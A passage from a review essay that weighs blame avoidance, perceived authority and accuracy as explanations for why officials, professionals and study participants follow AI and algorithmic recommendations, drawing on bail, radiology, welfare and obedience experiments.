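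The effect was also limited. After the change, judges still demanded money or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found "tremendous variation" in how closely judges followed such tools, and little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because Albright counted first bail decisions, and a person who receives a more lenient first decision may still be jailed.

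None of this required anything that people would now call AI. Albright also cites research on sentencing guidelines in which calculation errors made recommendations too high or too low and affected the sentences judges imposed. The blame view predicts that a worksheet or a statute will protect officials from blame much as software does, but judges who simply trusted the worksheet would have made the same mistakes.

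### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Albright had to infer how much blame judges expected. Experiments with mock jurors measure blame directly, although they do not reveal whether professionals foresee it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in the journal *NEJM AI* by the radiology professor Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers varied what the participants learned about AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

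| What participants learned | Share who sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The same mistake brought much more blame when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI brought slightly less blame than having no AI.

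Bernstein and colleagues studied only missed diagnoses, so they did not measure the blame for acting on a false alarm. That blame is probably small when the only result is an unnecessary second scan. If so, a radiologist who wants to avoid blame has reason to accept the AI's alarms but be wary of its all-clears, and hospitals would get too many positive findings, much as regulators got too many reports from banks.

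Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologists, but it did not necessarily make disagreeing with the AI safer. The fall from 50% to 33% was among participants judging a radiologist who had agreed with the AI, so it means that relying on the AI's all-clear is less risky. Bernstein says people also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI once they know it makes mistakes.

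A radiologist can also reduce the blame by taking more care. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it. Three-quarters of the mock jurors found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. When the radiologist had looked twice, 53% did, about the same as in the earlier study when nobody mentioned AI. In the model's terms, the radiologist puts more effort into overriding in exchange for less blame if the override turns out to be wrong. Hospitals that buy AI to save time may not want to pay for the second look.

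In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

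When the AI recommended a standard dose, all three groups thought it less reasonable for the doctor to reject it than to accept it. Americans rated rejecting it 4.74 on average and accepting it 5.45. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings for accepting it (5.16) and rejecting it (5.03) did not differ meaningfully. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had earlier found the same pattern in a sample of 2,000 Americans in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

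Participants may have objected to the departure from standard care rather than to the rejection of AI advice, since a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose does both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose avoids this problem. In the American sample, doctors scored only 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. Agreeing with the AI therefore offered some protection even when it recommended the nonstandard dose. The protection was clear only for the standard dose among German adults, and only for the nonstandard dose among German physicians.

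These experiments support the assumption that people blame professionals more for contradicting a system, at least when the system was right or recommended standard care. But no doctor changed a diagnosis or treatment in any of them, and it is still unknown whether radiologists expect this blame and read scans differently as a result.

### Targets at naviHealth

Employees in some workplaces may know in advance what will happen to them if they disagree with an algorithm. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and had later narrowed the target to 1%. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four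 hours. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need and did not make coverage decisions, which followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In the model, a target like this raises the penalty for every override, including correct ones, rather than the blame for a wrong override. Once that penalty exceeds the blame for wrongly following the system, employees stop overriding altogether. If STAT's account is accurate, though, employees who kept to the target were mostly obeying their managers. They would have been complying in advance if they had stayed well inside the target to be safe, or stopped recommending longer stays because they expected a manager to object.

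The lawsuit over nH Predict has not resolved any of this. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reported that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), written in late September 2026, said that the case had since forced the company to turn over internal information. Potter was responding to social media posts that presented the suit as news and gave the algorithm an error rate of 90%. That figure comes from denials that patients appealed, a small and probably unrepresentative share of the total. The most useful documents for the blame view would be case notes in which employees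 first recorded how long they thought a patient should stay and then settled on the algorithm's number.

### When following is risky and when it is a relief

Following the system does not always protect officials from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often take the blame for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. Elish compared these people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology rather than a human driver. The paper's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

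An official who expects to be treated like this has a reason to override too often. Suppose a caseworker expects blame of 10 for wrongly following the system and 2 for wrongly overriding it, and counts the paperwork for an override as 1. She overrides whenever she thinks the chance that the system is wrong is above 25%, so she would pay many claims that she thinks are probably fraudulent. Bernstein's results offer some support for Elish, since half of the participants still sided against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. But Elish describes who takes the blame after an accident, whereas officials act on what they expect beforehand. A caseworker may wrongly believe, until she is blamed, that following the score will protect her.

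Sometimes a recommendation lets officials do what they already wanted to. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger, while few people will learn that a judge detained someone who would have caused no trouble. Suppose a judge expects 10 units of blame for a bad release and 2 for an unnecessary detention. She releases a defendant only if she is more than 83% sure that he will behave. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a bad release, she needs to be only 71% sure. A judge who is 75% sure now releases him, which is closer to what she would have decided if nobody could blame her.

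Albright's results fit this view well. The law recommended leniency, the option judges had more reason to fear. Judges in New York have similarly blamed a law, saying in court that it forced them to release people. Albright also cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where releases fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release from its risk tool. Officers may have released fewer people because they could no longer point to a recommendation as justification, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

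The blame view therefore does not imply that recommendations always push officials away from their own judgement. Paying a fraudulent claim was already risky for the caseworker before the software arrived, and a high score for a claim adds to that risk. A low score could instead let her pay a claim that she believes in but would have been nervous about.

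## The view that people obey AI as an authority

A caseworker who sees the system as an authority would follow its scores even if nobody could blame her for overriding them. She may believe that it knows better than she does, as an expert does, in which case she is deferring to it. Or she may believe that it is entitled to direct her, as a superior is. She may then suspend a claim that she is sure is valid, and if no rule told her to suspend it, she is complying in advance. Much of the evidence for this view does not separate the two beliefs.

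### Milgram's experiments

Participants in Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) thought they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told them to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time. The other person was an actor and received no shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Participants could keep their payment even if they stopped.

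Milgram thought people obeyed because of the situation, not because they had cruel personalities. Weggemans recounts in *Computer says no* (2025), a thesis on the authority of digital technology, that Milgram varied the situation to see what mattered. Participants obeyed less when an ordinary man gave the instructions, when they saw other people rebel, and when they could see or hear the person receiving the shocks. The variation with the ordinary man is the most useful comparison for AI, because it changed the source of the order while keeping the order much the same.

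Milgram's experimenter had authority both as the person in charge and as an expert. He told participants to continue and assured them that the shocks would cause no permanent damage. Someone who obeyed may have felt bound by the order, or may have believed a scientist who seemed to know what was safe.

Weggemans argues that people learn from childhood to recognise authority by cues such as uniforms, titles and the obedience of others. People then follow a learned routine, often without much thought, and a computer can also supply such cues. One example in the thesis is the American no-fly list. Airline staff refused to let some federal air marshals board flights they were supposed to protect, because their names resembled those of terrorism suspects. According to one marshal, some planes left with no marshal on board.

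The staff may well have seen the computer as an authority, but they also had to enforce a government list and had good reason to fear the consequences of letting a suspect board. Weggemans also suggests that people may recognise the authority of a system's designers rather than that of the technology itself. Researchers can remove the penalties and vary the source in an experiment, but not at an airport.

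### A chatbot that told people to cheat

*When Humans Obey AI* reports six studies with 972 participants, which produced a ten-item questionnaire called the Obedience to AI Scale. The scale measures whether people see AI as a legitimate authority and whether they defer to its instructions. In the final study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-roll task. Participants who scored higher on the scale behaved more dishonestly.

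In tasks of this kind, people usually roll a die and earn more for reporting a higher number, so someone who wants the money may welcome an instruction to cheat. This is an important difference from Milgram's experiments, whose participants gained nothing by continuing.

The scale's correlations with personality make this explanation hard to dismiss. High scorers tended to be less agreeable and to have more of the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), and people with these traits might cheat more regardless of what a chatbot told them. The paper proposes two routes to obedience, "conformity-submission" and "dominance-exploitation". A participant who submits defers to the chatbot, while one who exploits the situation presumably does what he wants and shifts responsibility to the chatbot.

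A correlation between scale scores and cheating cannot distinguish between these people. That would require comparing how much high scorers cheat when a chatbot tells them to, when a person tells them to, and when nobody does. The result is still useful because it connects what people said about AI's authority to what they did. But the chatbot gave an explicit instruction, so the participants who followed it were not complying in advance.

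### Following advice that is plainly wrong

If people follow advice that they can see is wrong, it is harder to argue that they simply trusted an expert. In *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, Liel and Zalmanson (2020) gave simple visual judgement tasks to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers saw misleading advice that they believed an AI had calculated. Liel and Zalmanson's conference paper *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* reported three studies with 1,085 participants, who followed the wrong advice in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. In a later set of four experiments with 1,445 participants, 19% to 26.5% of them followed the wrong advice even though they were able to answer correctly, according to AIM Lab (2026), Zalmanson's research group.

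The method comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who asked people to make an easy visual judgement after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group in 37% of trials on average (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026, *More Isn't Always Better*). The rates for AI advice are lower, but still surprisingly high for advice from software.

Researchers usually attribute such mistakes to confidence in the AI's judgement or a wish to save attention. In their journal article *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) propose a third explanation, which they call normative pressure. Algorithms have a legitimate place in many workplaces, so people may feel they ought to go along with them.

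In the 2020 experiments, workers found the AI's recommendations persuasive even compared with recommendations that supposedly came from a crowd. Accepting advice from a crowd takes no more effort than accepting it from an AI, so saving attention cannot be the whole explanation. The workers must have thought differently about the two sources. They may have assumed that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes, or that it had more right to settle the answer.

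Normative pressure is the explanation closest to anticipatory compliance. Suppose a worker can see that the AI has miscounted the dots in a picture. The client who posted the job chose to display the AI's count and can refuse to pay her. She may conclude that the client wants workers to agree with the AI, although the instructions contain no such request. If so, she is complying with the client, and the AI gets its authority from the client. She might also be afraid of losing her payment, in which case the fear view explains her behaviour just as well. To separate these explanations, researchers could guarantee payment and tell workers that the client will never see their individual answers.

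Agreement among several AIs can also look like social pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from panels of one, three or five AIs. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Similarly, Milgram's participants were less obedient when they saw other people rebel.

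But people also have a good reason to be more impressed by unanimous advice. Each AI in the experiment was right 70% of the time. If three such advisers made their mistakes independently, the chance that a unanimous answer was right would be:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If one adviser dissented, the chance that the majority was right would fall to 70%, the same as for a single AI. The real AIs were similar models trained on the same data, so they probably shared some mistakes, which made their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers. Participants who trusted a unanimous panel somewhat too much may have misjudged how independent its members were, without feeling any obligation to agree.

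### Handing decisions to a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

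In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven such puzzles, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

| Help available | Correct answers |
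|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| A chatbot that was right | 71.0% |
| A chatbot that was wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure probably overstates how submissive people were. The chatbot made mistakes that people tend to make on their own, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed bad advice would have given the same answer anyway. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. This is a better measure of the harm it did, although it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot.

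Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. This suggests that they believed its answers, because a person who follows an order against her own judgement has no reason to feel more certain that she is right.

Another of the experiments also suggests that participants treated the chatbot as an adviser rather than a superior. Shaw and Nave offered some of 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. People have good reason to stop listening to an adviser who makes mistakes, even though the same mistakes would not release them from a duty to obey a superior.

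Cognitive surrender is therefore mostly a form of deference, and nothing suggests that participants agreed to please anyone. Shaw and Nave build a larger theory on these results. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where they work, summarises it as the claim that AI now influences decision making as much as intuition and deliberation do. Results from one kind of puzzle are weak evidence for that claim, especially since participants did not use the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles.

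Some people do submit to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "authority projection", which means treating the AI's guidance as superior or definitive. In moderate cases, users regularly placed the AI's judgement above their own, and in severe cases they treated it as a sovereign or a god. Some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions.

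People who ask software for permission it has never demanded seem to be submitting before they receive any order. But this is rare. The technology news site The Decoder reports authority projection in one in 3,900 interactions, and some of the cases the classifier found are mistakes. Users most often gave the AI the role of an expert or mentor, but the next largest group was users who had made the AI call *them* master. Other conversations were role-play, and a person who calls a chatbot "Master" in a game may ignore its advice outside the game.

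Cases in which users acted against their own judgement are more useful for this view. Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. Users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, and then regretted it. Some wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Among conversations that carried a risk of such harm, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated the AI as an authority.

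This is only a correlation. Someone going through a divorce may be more likely both to look for an authority and to send a message she regrets. The count also leaves out anyone who didn't return to the conversation and tell the AI. These users had asked for the scripts themselves, whereas a caseworker whose office installs a scoring system has not sought out an authority. The users also rated risky conversations more favorably than average, which Sharma and colleagues think could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

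### A rule from ChatGPT and a rule from a stranger

None of this shows that an AI has more authority than a person would have in its place. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested this in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* with 977 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth $0.10 each. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a "Stop" button, and the participant earned whatever was left. Stopping early did not save any time, because participants still had to wait for the remaining seconds to pass. Participants could earn the most money, $2, by pressing the button immediately.

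The screen also showed a minus sign that would change to a plus at some point, and the instructions gave a rule to press "Stop" only after the change. The sign changed after 12 seconds, when 12 coins had gone, so following the rule cost a participant $1.20 and left them with $0.80 at most.

Suri and colleagues told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and 490 that another Prolific user had. Both statements had some basis in fact, since ChatGPT chose to impose the rule in 45 of 100 separate chats, and 28.2% of 291 Prolific users had done so in an earlier study. Participants had to identify the source correctly before they could start.

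In each group, 313 people followed the rule, or 64.3% of those who thought it came from ChatGPT and 63.9% of those who thought it came from a person. Suri and colleagues had predicted that people would comply more with a human.

Fear of a penalty cannot easily explain such high compliance, because there was no penalty for breaking the rule. Before the task began, participants had to work out what they would earn if they stopped before the sign changed and if they stopped after. In both cases, the answer was the value of the coins left. Breaking the rule also harmed nobody, so participants had little reason to expect blame. Some might still have worried about what the researchers would think of them, but that worry was the same in both groups.

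Suri and colleagues interpret the result using a framework called CRISP, which treats compliance (C) as depending on respect for rules as such (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and concern for others (P). In the coins task, incentives favour breaking the rule and concern for others is irrelevant, which leaves respect for rules and social expectations. To measure these, the researchers asked participants what they thought other people had done, and whether they themselves would follow the rule if different shares of other people disapproved of breaking it.

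| | Rule from ChatGPT | Rule from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| Average guess at how many others followed it | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Would follow it whatever others thought | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| Would follow it if 0–20% disapproved of breaking it | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| Would follow it if 81–100% disapproved | 73.9% | 79.6% |

No difference between the two columns was statistically significant. About a third of participants in each group would have followed the rule regardless of what others thought, and many of the rest cared about other people's disapproval whether or not the rule came from a machine.

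A difference that is not significant may still exist, so Suri and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set the threshold at 6.7 percentage points, based on an earlier estimate of how much compliance changes when participants try to please the experimenter. The data ruled out a larger difference in either direction, but not a smaller one. A simple calculation from the two compliance rates gives a 90% confidence interval from about 5 points lower for ChatGPT to about 5 points higher. If an organisation gave such a rule to 1,000 people, changing its source might still change what about 50 of them did.

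Participants also rated how close they felt to each source by moving two circles together, on a scale from 1 (far apart) to 11 (almost overlapping). The average rating was 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT. Feeling close to the source did not significantly predict who followed the rule in the task, so there is no clear evidence that the lower rating reduced ChatGPT's authority.

Closeness did predict what people said they would do in the hypothetical cases. When few others disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 51% of the participants who felt closer to it would have complied, compared with 37% of those who felt more distant. The pattern was similar for the human source. This may not mean that closeness makes people obey. Participants answered the closeness question after finishing the coins task and the hypothetical cases, and people who like following rules may also tend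 to feel close to whoever sets the rules.

Neither trust in the source nor attitudes to AI explained who complied. This counts somewhat against the idea that people follow an AI because they think it knows better, although expertise matters little for an arbitrary rule about a plus sign.

ChatGPT may have had as little authority in this experiment as the person it was compared with, an anonymous stranger with no standing. In other experiments with similar tasks, where the researchers set the rule, between 51% and 65% of people complied. In an earlier study by Suri, Gächter, Kube and a colleague, compliance was much the same whether the rule came from the researchers, a political ally, a political opponent or a stranger. People seem to have respected the rule itself, whoever had made it, though they may have credited every rule to the researchers, who had put it on the screen.

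Participants followed a rule that did not bind them, even though it cost them money, which is part of what anticipatory compliance means. But they were given the rule and did not have to guess what anyone wanted, whereas a caseworker who reads a score of 82 as an order to suspend has to come up with the rule herself.

### Supervisors, analysts and cadets

Milgram found that the source of an order mattered a great deal, while Suri and colleagues found that it hardly mattered. The most likely reason for the difference is that obeying Milgram's orders seemed to hurt someone. People may follow a harmless rule from anybody but want a better reason before doing something they think is wrong.

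*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) fits this explanation. Comparing an AI supervisor with a human one is better than comparing a rule from ChatGPT with a rule from a stranger, because both supervisors have a position that entitles them to give instructions. If employees still obey the human more, the AI has less authority in the cases where obedience does most harm. This does not contradict the experiment in which a chatbot told people to cheat, which found that some people are more willing than others to do wrong when an AI tells them to. It is quite possible that the same people would be even more willing if a human asked.

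Soldiers might defer more than civilians because their profession teaches them to follow orders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains officers, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

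The cadets deferred to the AI less often than the public did. In the easier trials with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

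The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, who were barely better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. The gap in deference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Growing familiarity with AI over those three years could account for part of the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence that military training protects people from deferring too much.

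The comparison between AI and human advisers is more reliable, because the researchers randomly varied the type of adviser within each group. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials when an AI advised them and 6.1% when a human did. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The differences between types of adviser were significant in the full public survey of 9,000 people, which included the 702, so advice from an AI may be slightly more persuasive, by an amount too small to detect in a smaller sample.

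Cadets responded much more to evidence of quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, whether it was an AI or a human. People treat experts the same way when trying to judge their reliability. Both advisers were presented as members of the participant's team, though, and neither could give orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could instead instruct soldiers, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Soldiers who followed those procedures would be obeying their commanders rather than the algorithm.

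### Small stakes and borrowed authority

Obeying in the coins task cost people $1.20, once, in a study that paid most of them around $3, and nobody else was harmed. In a benefits office, a caseworker who follows a bad score loses little, but the claimant may be unable to pay the rent. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott's result suggests that the caseworker might resist an AI's instruction more when she can see this harm, though she might stop noticing it after handling many claims. Suri and colleagues suggest studying rules that affect other people, and repeated contact with an AI that makes rules, but their own experiment covers a single 20-second decision.

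Online participants also have no career at the organisation that runs the experiment. They do not see colleagues accept the system's recommendations every day, and no manager has told them that the system is the future of the department. Software would acquire the legitimacy that Liel and Zalmanson describe in workplaces where these influences are present. An experiment that presents a rule as ChatGPT's choice, with no employer behind it, may therefore miss most of the authority that AI systems have at work.

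An office could test for this. Caseworkers would record their own decision on each claim, then see a recommendation to suspend, which the office would attribute at random to the software alone, to a supervisor, or to software that the supervisor has endorsed. The office would have to promise that nobody would review individual decisions, and the caseworkers would have to believe it. If they abandoned their own decisions as often for the software alone as for the supervisor, the software would have an authority of its own. If they did so mainly when the supervisor had endorsed the software, they would be complying with the supervisor, and better software would not change that.

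## The view that people resist AI advice, or are right to follow it

Researchers who hold the fourth view doubt that fear, blame and perceived authority explain as much compliance as other researchers claim. Some point out that people often ignore AI advice, or follow only the parts that suit them. Others argue that people who follow it are often right to, because the system makes fewer mistakes than they do.

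These two arguments are in tension. If a benefits office's software is more accurate than its caseworkers, a caseworker who ignores it is harming claimants, so her resistance is not reassuring. Neither argument explains why people follow advice, since a caseworker may follow a correct score only because she fears her manager.

### Ignoring advice or choosing from it

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites experiments in which people knowingly gave up accuracy to gain some control over an algorithm's output.

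They also suggest why studies of aversion and studies of automation bias seem to contradict each other. Automation bias appears mostly in diagnosis, such as when a pilot reads instruments or a doctor reads a scan, where a person could in principle discover the right answer. Aversion appears mostly in forecasts of human behaviour, where every forecaster is often wrong and users soon notice. If this is correct, a caseworker is more likely to follow software too closely when it judges whether a payslip is forged than when it predicts whether a claimant will commit fraud next year.

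Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed public officials about the algorithmic tools they used. The most common response was to combine the tool with their own judgement, followed by ignoring it. Deferring to it was rare. Interviews probably understate deference, because few professionals like to say that they follow a computer's recommendations, and some may not realise how much a score has influenced them.

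The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc avoided this problem by running experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The two groups followed it about equally, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. This result shows only that the algorithm had no more influence than the expert, and both groups could still have given the prediction too much weight.

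A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, gave the same result. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was no stronger for algorithmic advice than for human advice. It did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. The researchers suggest that these officials were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may also have made them more careful about how they answered surveys.

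Because of selective adherence, overrides don't necessarily show independent thinking. Suppose a caseworker receives 100 high scores for claimants with Dutch names and 100 for claimants with foreign names, and overrides 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. Her overall override rate of 20% looks reasonable, but if the software is wrong equally often about both groups, she is leaving more of its mistakes uncorrected for claimants with foreign names. She is not complying in advance either, because she follows the scores that match what she already believed.

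### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study what trained staff do when a child may be in danger, which experiments with invented teachers cannot show. In August 2016 the county's child-welfare hotline introduced a tool that scored calls from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that a child would end up in care or that someone would call about the child again. Staff used the score to help decide whether to investigate. When the score for the risk of care reached 18, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

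For some time, the tool calculated certain inputs wrongly, often recording a zero where the records contained something else, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done in 2016 and 2017.

| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Calls labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
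| Displayed score of 11–15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which was correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff paid attention to the tool. Among calls that deserved the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But their decisions matched the corrected scores better than the scores on their screens. They could have done this without noticing that the software was faulty, because they had listened to the call and could look up the family's records, both of which contained information that the faulty score had left out.

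A corrected score is still only an estimate, but social workers' decisions provided a later check. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, they accepted more than half of the cases for services when that score was too low, compared with 15% of the other cases. This suggests that staff had recognised families in real difficulty, although nobody can check the calls they dropped.

They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated calls less often than other calls with the same displayed score, but only when that score was in the highest range. Perhaps they found it easier to add an investigation than to refuse one, since overlooking an abused child is a worse mistake than making an unnecessary visit. The 57% figure is also hard to interpret because most of the errors were small. A call that the tool wrongly labelled "mandatory" may have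 had a correct score of 17 and been worth investigating anyway.

Staff dropped a third of the "mandatory" calls even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. In the blame model, having to ask for approval discourages overrides. But a supervisor who approves a decision also shares the blame for it, so the rule may have made some overrides safer for staff.

Conditions at the hotline favoured independent judgement, because staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed and could still see the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Staff who have never screened a call without a score may be less able to form their own view.

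### Judges who did worse than a points system

The hotline staff were correcting a malfunction. When a system works as intended, overriding it may do more harm than good. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool added up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. It recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest.

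Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

To find out whether these overrides were any good, Angelova and colleagues had to separate skill from strictness. A strict judge will see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

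effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 (20%) miss court or get arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores (17.5%) would have done so, her discretion has raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, which meant the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate in those cases is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers followed the trend across judges up to a release rate of 100% to estimate what would have happened if the court had released every defendant below that score.

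On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them, so the court could not let only those judges override it.

The less skilled judges seem to have misused information that the algorithm lacked. They gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After a defendant on release was accused of a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

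Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from hiring and medicine. Hiring managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse employees, and when doctors departed from a guideline on a heart condition, there was usually no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

These results are strong evidence that following a recommendation can be sensible even for an experienced professional. But they depend on a narrow goal. Judges in this city could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, which made it possible to say who was right. A caseworker must also consider hardship, and her software may estimate only fraud. She may agree entirely with a high score and still pay the claim because the family is about to lose its home.

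The judges' skill is also little guide to their motives. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain in the period just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. If judges followed recommendations only because they found them accurate, an approaching election should have made no difference. The timing fits Albright's suggestion that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Judges can therefore follow a sound recommendation because they are nervous about voters.

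### When an AI's answer should replace one's own

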